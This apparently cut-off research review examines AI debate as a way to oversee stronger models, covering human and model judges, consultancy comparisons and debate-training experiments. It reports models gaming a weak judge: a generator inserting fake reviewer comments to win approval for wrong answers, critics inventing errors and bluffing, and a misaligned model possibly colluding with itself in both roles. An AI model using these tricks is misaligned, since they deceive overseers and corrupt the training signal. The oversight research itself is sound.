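Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) were the first to train models on prover-estimator debate, though other researchers have trained models on simpler debate games. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The generator and the critic both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims by majority vote.

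Neither side clearly improved. The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the generator's average reward stayed mostly negative. According to the paper's summary, the models collapsed into uninformative strategies or exploited the critic's weaknesses. However, the detailed results show that the generator hardly changed, since its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. It had little chance to change, because training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the generator only once every five rounds, for at most 20 updates.

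Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, with similar results. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The critic gave each one a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure and that ordinary training doesn't lead models to the strategies the theory describes. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models could barely play the game. Guan and Hou also used short debates and didn't test obfuscated arguments. They trained the critic on correct verdicts for the subclaims, which made its task easier than in the original protocol. The critic still failed to improve, which shows how hard it is for small models to give sensible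 probabilities for claims written in ordinary language.

They propose making sure the judge's verdicts are reliable and training the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate, before training the two models together. They would wait until that works to test the models on long arguments with hidden errors, the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed to solve.

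## Whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict

The theory of debate is about models trained to debate nearly as well as they can. Most experiments are simpler. Researchers have people or existing models argue, without training them, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. The judge usually chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

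These experiments mostly use free-form debate, where each side argues as it likes without having to narrow the dispute to one checkable step. The proofs about splitting claims therefore don't apply to them. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

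### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers with limited time to look at the passage did no better with the arguments than without them.

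*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) then tested whether letting each side reply would help. Professional writers added counter-arguments and earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the passage. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading both rounds of argument and 74.8% when they had only the passage and the quotes chosen to support each side, but the difference was not significant. Both groups had the quotes, which had proved useful in the earlier experiment, so the arguments gave no detectable benefit beyond the quotes.

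In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges see only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for an assigned answer. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, judges were about equally accurate in debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes.

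Models did better in an experiment published about three months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used the same kind of question, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. A tool showed the judge whether each quote appeared in the story. Debates and consultancies had the same word limit, so debate couldn't do better just by giving the judge more text.

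| Experiment | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, passage available | People | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

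A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with full access. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive speeches, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. When speakers faced an opponent, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

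### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge lacked a fact that the debaters could quote. If the question was why a character left the ship, the debater with the right answer could quote the sentence that explains it, and the judge only had to recognise that it answered the question. A good search tool might help the judge as much as the debate did. The quote checker also made the judge's task easier, because debaters could mislead by quoting selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quote as genuine.

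A judge reviewing the booking function can usually read all the code but has trouble telling whether it is right. A critic that quotes a line helps only if it explains what goes wrong there and the judge can follow the explanation.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using the same models on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judges saw the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from a small model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article. It leaves out the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could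 judge and on which debate made no significant difference.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped most, every judge did better by reading the article itself. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate or make no difference. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

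Experiments that hide the text from the judge resemble some real reviews. Nobody can read every file in a large codebase, so a critic that finds the relevant lines is useful. But success in these experiments doesn't show that debate helps a judge with reasoning it couldn't have done alone.

### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions in the 2024 study, including those where it hardly beat the judge working alone. This is partly because the usual consultant has to defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

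As before, a is the share of answers that are right, and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

judge's accuracy = at + (1 − a)(1 − f).

Suppose the judge does no checking and accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong (t = f = 0.9). If the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the text questions with nothing hidden, the judge is right about 77% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1). A debate that left the judge right 70% of the time would do better than the first consultancy and worse than the second, although the judge behaves the same way in both.

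But the 77% comes entirely from the consultant's knowledge. A developer who wants to reward right answers needs f to be low. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, judges found right and wrong answers about equally convincing. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Total accuracy was often higher in consultancy because most of the chosen answers were right. Debate therefore looks better as a source of training rewards than as a way to answer questions.

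Assigning answers also distorts the comparison by changing which questions the consultant gets wrong. A consultant that chooses freely is wrong mostly on hard questions, where the judge is likely to be wrong too. A consultant with an assigned answer is also wrong on easy questions, and judges caught more of these errors. Models trained to be honest may also argue badly for an answer they think is wrong, which would help the honest side in debate too.

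Debate also differs from consultancy because the judge hears both answers defended. To separate this effect from that of the debaters responding to each other, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, included a *double consultancy*. The judge reads a speech for each answer, but neither speaker has seen the other's. Any advantage that debate has over this format must come from that exchange between the debaters.

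### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often start with their own view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, with no significant difference between the two formats.

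In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements for each. One pair consisted of the true statement that a European reactor produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy and the false statement that it never sustained a reaction. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three speeches of up to 100 words each, and also played the consultant. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments and asked everyone for their opinion and confidence beforehand. No one judged more than one debate or consultancy.

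The main comparison came out as follows:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Consultancy changed more minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, versus 58 to 68 in debate.

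The evidence that debate moved people toward the right answers is stronger than the evidence that they were reliable afterwards. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Someone who guessed on all 92 questions would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time, and the gap between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be chance.

People who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has achieved controlled fusion, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Those with a true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which suggests they had learned something general, but this too was not significantly above chance.

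Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. Without any instructions about what to believe, most already knew the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

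Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by about as much as debate did, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage there.

The researchers also told judge models to hold a true or a false general belief, so that some would have an error to correct. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that keeps the false answer may only be following the first instruction.

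Ten topics are a narrow basis for conclusions about debate in general. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts verified them. In every topic, the true side says that a technology or discovery exists and the false side denies or minimises it. A debater can often settle such a dispute with one familiar fact. In a debate about whether supersonic passenger flight had proved unworkable in the 1970s, the honest side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The debate gave the judge missing information, much as the debates about stories did, although nobody had hidden a text. The results may not carry over to disputes where the true answer is that something doesn't exist, or where the judge has to follow several steps of reasoning.

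### Panels of judges

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 64.8% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes a poorly informed panel less accurate than a single judge. Debate could help such a panel by raising each judge's chance of being right above 50% before they vote.

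The human results fit this. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting may have helped because confident people were more often right. In the wider pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75.

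Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In groups that discussed the question online, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion among models could do harm. The researchers set up panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and gave two of them one general belief and the third the opposite belief. When the judges had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority 5.1%. Even when agreement was optional, lone judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time.

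Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels had also received different personal backgrounds, such as a religion and a political affiliation, so it's unclear whether the models or the backgrounds caused the difference. Moving from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain in any format, as one would expect if the extra judges mostly make the same errors as the first three.

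### When the judge is much weaker

Debate is meant for judges that are much weaker than the models they supervise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the success of oversight changes as that gap grows. It measures the gap in Elo, the rating system used in chess, with ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger model should win about 91% of comparisons.

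The researchers had models of different strengths play four games, each between a supervisor and a model trying to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the supervisor and wins by choosing the right answer. The other three games were the party game Mafia, a search for sabotage hidden in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate the chance of success when a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and the estimate uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of this.

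At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game. A judge that picks a side at random succeeds in half of debates, while random players almost never win the other games. The debate judge therefore does hardly better than chance, even though debate has the highest success rate. As the gap grows, the estimates for the other games keep falling, while the debate estimate levels off near 50%.

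These are extrapolations from models that researchers had prompted to deceive, and the debaters never worked together against the judge. In the debates themselves, the judge's strength mattered more than the debaters'. On questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges chose the right answer more often, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the misconceptions. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only a little. Khan and colleagues reported a larger effect, but their debates were about stories that the judge couldn't read, where a better debater can help by finding better quotes.

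### Why the results conflict

Whether the judge can read the source text accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. The best evidence comes from the 2024 study, where the benefit of debate over answering alone mostly disappeared once the judge could see all the text, even though the models and rules stayed the same. Access to the text may also help explain why Michael and colleagues found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not, since only the judges in the Parrish study could consult the passage. But the debates in the Michael study were also longer, and no experiment has varied access and length separately.

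The same data can look encouraging or disappointing depending on the baseline. Debate nearly always beats a consultant who has to defend wrong answers half the time, but it often doesn't beat a judge that answers alone with the same information.

Debates between models failed in 2023 and worked in 2024, probably because the debaters were better. Human judges were about as accurate with AI consultants in both years (80% and 78%), but their accuracy with AI debaters rose from 78% to 88%. The questions and judges differed, so this comparison is rough.

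The effect of the judge's ability is less clear. Several results suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit for their weakest judge, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Human judges don't fit this pattern easily. They knew less than any of the models about the topics Carro and colleagues chose, yet they improved while Gemma 3 4B got much worse. People may be better at weighing opposing arguments, or models may have had little practice at it, since developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

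Nothing measured so far explains why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. They started with almost the same accuracy and read debates on the same questions. A preference for related models is an unlikely explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate. One judge may have tested the debaters' claims while the other accepted whichever argument sounded better. Elasky and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in judges' written reasoning.

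## What happens when models are trained by debate

Developers who use debate in training need a judge that picks the right side and whose verdicts lead the generator to do better work. An experiment on models that haven't been trained by debate can't show whether the work improves, because training changes both the work and the arguments that the judge reads. A judge that picks the right side with an untrained critic may fail once the critic has learned what persuades it.

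*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early success. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with debaters trained this way. Training a consultant to persuade the judge didn't improve accuracy in the same way. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

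### The training loop

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer. Training repeated these steps:

1. The generator reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a short critique.
3. The frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
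4. The generator earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions and critiques like those that earned high rewards.

One model writes both the solution and the critique, with a different prompt for each. It can reason privately before it writes, but the judge sees only the finished text.

The algorithm varies the solution and the critique one at a time to separate their effects. In about half of the training examples, it samples several solutions to the same problem, each with its own critique, and updates the model on the solutions. In the rest, it keeps one solution and samples several critiques. Suppose four critiques of the same solution give the generator rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The critic gets 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so training favours the fourth critique.

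In debate training, the critic can lower the generator's reward by pointing out a mistake that the judge would have missed alone. This is meant to teach the generator to avoid such mistakes and to make the critic better at finding the ones that remain.

### Debate compared with a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems kept out of training. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

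The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, in which the judge voted without a critique, and with RLVR, in which the reference answers supplied the reward:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers consider the results after the peak more important. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts matched the truth, declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up much longer.

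The table flatters the judge alone, because a developer without the correct answers would probably train past the 72.6% peak.

The evidence comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the reference answers, so the 45% is a rough estimate. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used half of each batch to train the critic. The generator therefore changed more slowly, which could have delayed reward hacking even if the critic didn't help. Training with the judge alone at the lower rate would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

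Irving and colleagues had feared that training might go in cycles. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from slightly different points in training. The generator improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither clearly improved, and there was no obvious cycling.

### What the generator learned without a critic

When trained only to satisfy the judge, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also used unjustified shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

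In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator's solution always put letter 9 first, followed by whichever of letters 1 to 7 remained, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

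The generator's solution included the comment "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, but this run had no critic. The solution also included an imaginary judge's explanation of why 128 was right. The real judge restated the argument and accepted it.

During training, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues found that the shorter replies were more superficial and often just repeated the generator's steps. The judge's parameters were frozen, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. A judge can therefore start approving solutions without properly checking them, even when the judge itself isn't being trained.

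These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, RLVR produced a large gap between performance on the training problems and on new ones, while training on the judge's votes produced only a small gap. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works on only some. A few exploitable problems might therefore be enough to teach the generator a trick it can use on almost any other problem.

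Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the generator exploited this setup even faster. In the other, the generator had to write short, numbered steps that were easier to check, but its accuracy peaked lower and later fell more sharply.

### What the critic learned

When trained with a critic, the generator did not develop the habit of writing favourable reviews of its own work, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge. It also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

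In one problem, the generator had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. It showed that one of them must be at least about 3.62, then assumed that it could equal this limit. The critic objected that it couldn't, because an equation that needed three real solutions would then have only one. The judge worked through the equation, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. In another case, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge rechecked the algebra and accepted the solution.

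Early in training, the critic often agreed that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, because it received a higher reward whenever the judge voted against the generator.

The critiques also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, they grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to a commentary on the work by Kenton and colleagues. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to the solution, whereas the generator has to write a solution that withstands any attack.

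The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones in proportion to the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, debate training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge.

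A word limit may also keep out useful objections. A critic can describe the fault with back-to-back meetings in a sentence, but it may need several paragraphs to explain a fault that depends on how parts of a large program interact. Training then does less to discourage the generator from making faults that take long to explain.

### Weaker judges and misleading players

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator started reward hacking sooner than it had with the standard judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped further. With a critic and a chance to answer it, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a critic.

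The arguments were often poor. In debates without a rebuttal, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Most of its valid objections were to copying mistakes. When the generator could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations too, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

The researchers also tested prompts that told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The generator followed these instructions at first, though it sometimes revealed them with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about a fifth of training it had mostly stopped following them, and it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. Solving the problem correctly was probably an easier way to win votes than hiding an error.

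With the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The generator's peak accuracy was still about the same as in debates without instructions to mislead.

Misalignment created by a prompt is mild, since training can easily teach a model to ignore the prompt. A model with a learned hidden goal might behave differently in both roles, and it could use both to fool the judge instead of competing with itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives no reliable signal in that case. They hope to avoid the problem by starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

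### Rewarding the critic for the truth

The critic might bluff because it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, or because bluffing earns reward. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed generator. One critic earned reward for giving a correct verdict itself, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another earned reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

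The model could therefore learn to recognise many of the errors, but it had trouble learning to convince the judge. The judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have stuck to its first impression. The second task was also harder in that the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

This limits how much better critics can help if the judge stays the same. Even a developer who trained a critic to find every error would still need a judge that changed its verdict when the critic was right.

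### A critic that made the judge worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another 2026 experiment, in which debate improved the generator but made the judge less reliable. Qwen3-30B-A3B played the generator and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. On new competition problems, the generator was more accurate after training with debate than after training with the judge alone, but less accurate than after RLVR.

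Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, in strong language, as incomplete or inadequate. In a version where each side gave two speeches, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer answer. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

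With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the same problem developed more slowly and was less severe. But this judge was almost perfect at the start, and every training method led to similar accuracy, so debate could not have helped much.

Kenton and colleagues ran each method only once, and they had spent more time improving the prompts for debate than for the judge alone. They also limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens, which they suspect was necessary because the model could already solve most of the problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens.

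### Whether a dishonest critic is good enough

A generator learns from differences in reward, so it can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. Let t again be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. A right solution earns t − f more than a wrong one on average. In the Qwen experiment, the generator made eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm subtracted their average reward from the reward for each attempt. A critic that lowered all eight rewards by the same amount would therefore not change what the generator learned.

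The following numbers are invented, but they show how a harsh critic can still help:

| | Right solutions accepted (t) | Wrong solutions accepted (f) | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, before training | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Judge alone, after reward hacking | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Judge with a harsh critic | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Judge with a critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

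With the harsh critic, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns a much larger reward than it does after reward hacking. If the critic always wins, the generator has nothing to learn from. This may partly explain why accuracy collapsed when critiques had no word limit.

For this reason, Kenton and colleagues don't count the critic's lies as a failure of the method. They plan to keep only the generator's first solution after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues a case whatever the truth is. They were less satisfied with the quality of its arguments, which included demands that the judge find against the generator because of a catastrophic flaw.

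Their position is reasonable if the critic's attacks succeed more often against wrong work than against right work. But that average can hide a harmful pattern. Suppose a critic can always turn the judge against a booking function by complaining that it has too few comments. Training then rewards the generator for adding comments, even if they make the code harder to read. In mathematics, a developer can check for a loss of accuracy using reference answers, but they might never notice a decline in qualities that have no automatic test.

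A dishonest critic is also unsuitable for checking finished work. In the example above, a company screening booking functions with the harsh critic would throw away 60% of the correct ones. And because the same model plays both roles, training it to bluff as a critic could affect its behaviour elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's solutions but not its honesty on other tasks, and they list the effect of debate on deception as a question for future work.

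The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is false. They also suggest having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, so the critic can't save an attack for a speech the generator can't answer. Neither change has yet been shown to stop the bluffing.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested the roles separately in 2026 by using best-of-n selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each of its critiques and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate how often a correct solution would win under different amounts of selection.

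If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, and best-of-n draws n of them with replacement, the chance of selecting the one with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution is selected 18% of the time and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. The critic's selection is reversed, so it favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The researchers could therefore strengthen either side without changing the other.

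The experiments used 28 questions of three kinds. On programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered correctness. Adding a critic with no selection removed this effect. Adding the critic also reduced exploitation of the judge on formal proofs in Lean. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection with the judge alone already raised correctness by about 20 percentage points.

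On all three kinds of question, selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to correctness. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. Sonnet also had to write its critiques without reasoning first, and it often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which gave the judge a reason to doubt the real one too.

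Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to train alongside the generator. In preliminary runs, they trained the generator with existing models as critics and left the critics unchanged. The results were similar to those with no critic or worse. They give no detailed figures for these runs, so the evidence is thin.

The two findings may be compatible, because a critic that is good enough for light selection, such as best-of-n, may not be good enough for long training. Best-of-n can only choose among solutions the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. In reinforcement learning, the generator can discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next, as it did when it started writing its own reviews. The generator also has time to learn what an unchanging critic misses, as happened in the RLAC experiments on programming.

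A developer could find out how long the critic needs to train by training both sides, freezing copies of the critic at different stages, and continuing to train the generator against each copy. The critic in the Gemini experiment seemed to stop improving a quarter of the way through training, so a copy frozen at that point might work as well as one that keeps training, and it would leave more computation for the generator.

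### Whether rebuttals help

Letting the generator answer the critic helped in some experiments but not in others, and the judge's ability to reason may explain much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, where the judge gave its probability immediately without reasoning, a rebuttal improved correctness on programs and puzzles. A judge that can check an objection itself may need the generator's reply less.

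The Lean proofs are an exception, because the rebuttal reduced correctness there even though the judge was the same. Arcadia Alignment got better results on these by dropping the critic and letting Sonnet think longer before writing the proof. On programs and puzzles, the extra thinking helped less than debate, so the benefit of debate there didn't come only from using more text.

Who speaks last also matters. In both experiments where a rebuttal helped, the generator spoke last and could correct a false objection. In the Qwen experiment, the longer debates ended with the critic, which used its final speech for the attack.

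### How much the opponent contributes

Debate might help because the judge learns from the critic's arguments, or only because an opponent makes the judge harder to exploit. Another 2026 experiment separated these explanations by removing the arguments. As in Irving and colleagues' original experiment, a small neural network had to identify an image, such as a handwritten digit, from a few parts of it. It could see only 4 of 36 squares.

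In consultancy, a search program named an answer and chose all four squares to support it. In debate, an opposing program chose two of the squares to make that answer look wrong. The researchers varied the pressure on the judge by having each program pick at random from its best k options. With k = 1, a program always chose its best option, and with a large k, its choice was almost random.

With a frozen judge, the consultant's answers became less accurate as the pressure increased. Across six sets of images, accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between the weakest and strongest settings. With an opponent, the change ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain, so the opponent largely prevented the program from exploiting the judge.

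But averaging the judge's verdicts over random sets of squares, with no opponent, worked almost as well. At its best setting, debate beat this average by less than three points. When the researchers instead trained the judge on the squares that the programs chose, consultancy did as well as debate. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and debate reached at most 94.1%.

In this experiment, the opponent mainly kept the other program away from unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. The same effect could explain much of the result of the Gemini experiment, where the largest benefit was that accuracy didn't fall. Useful objections like the one about the 3.62 limit suggest that arguments also contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

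Neither of the alternatives that worked for images is easy to apply elsewhere. A judge can learn little about whether a program works from four random lines of it, even though four random squares of an image often give a fair idea of the digit. Training the judge requires correct answers, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most need debate.

### Whether the improvement lasts without a critic

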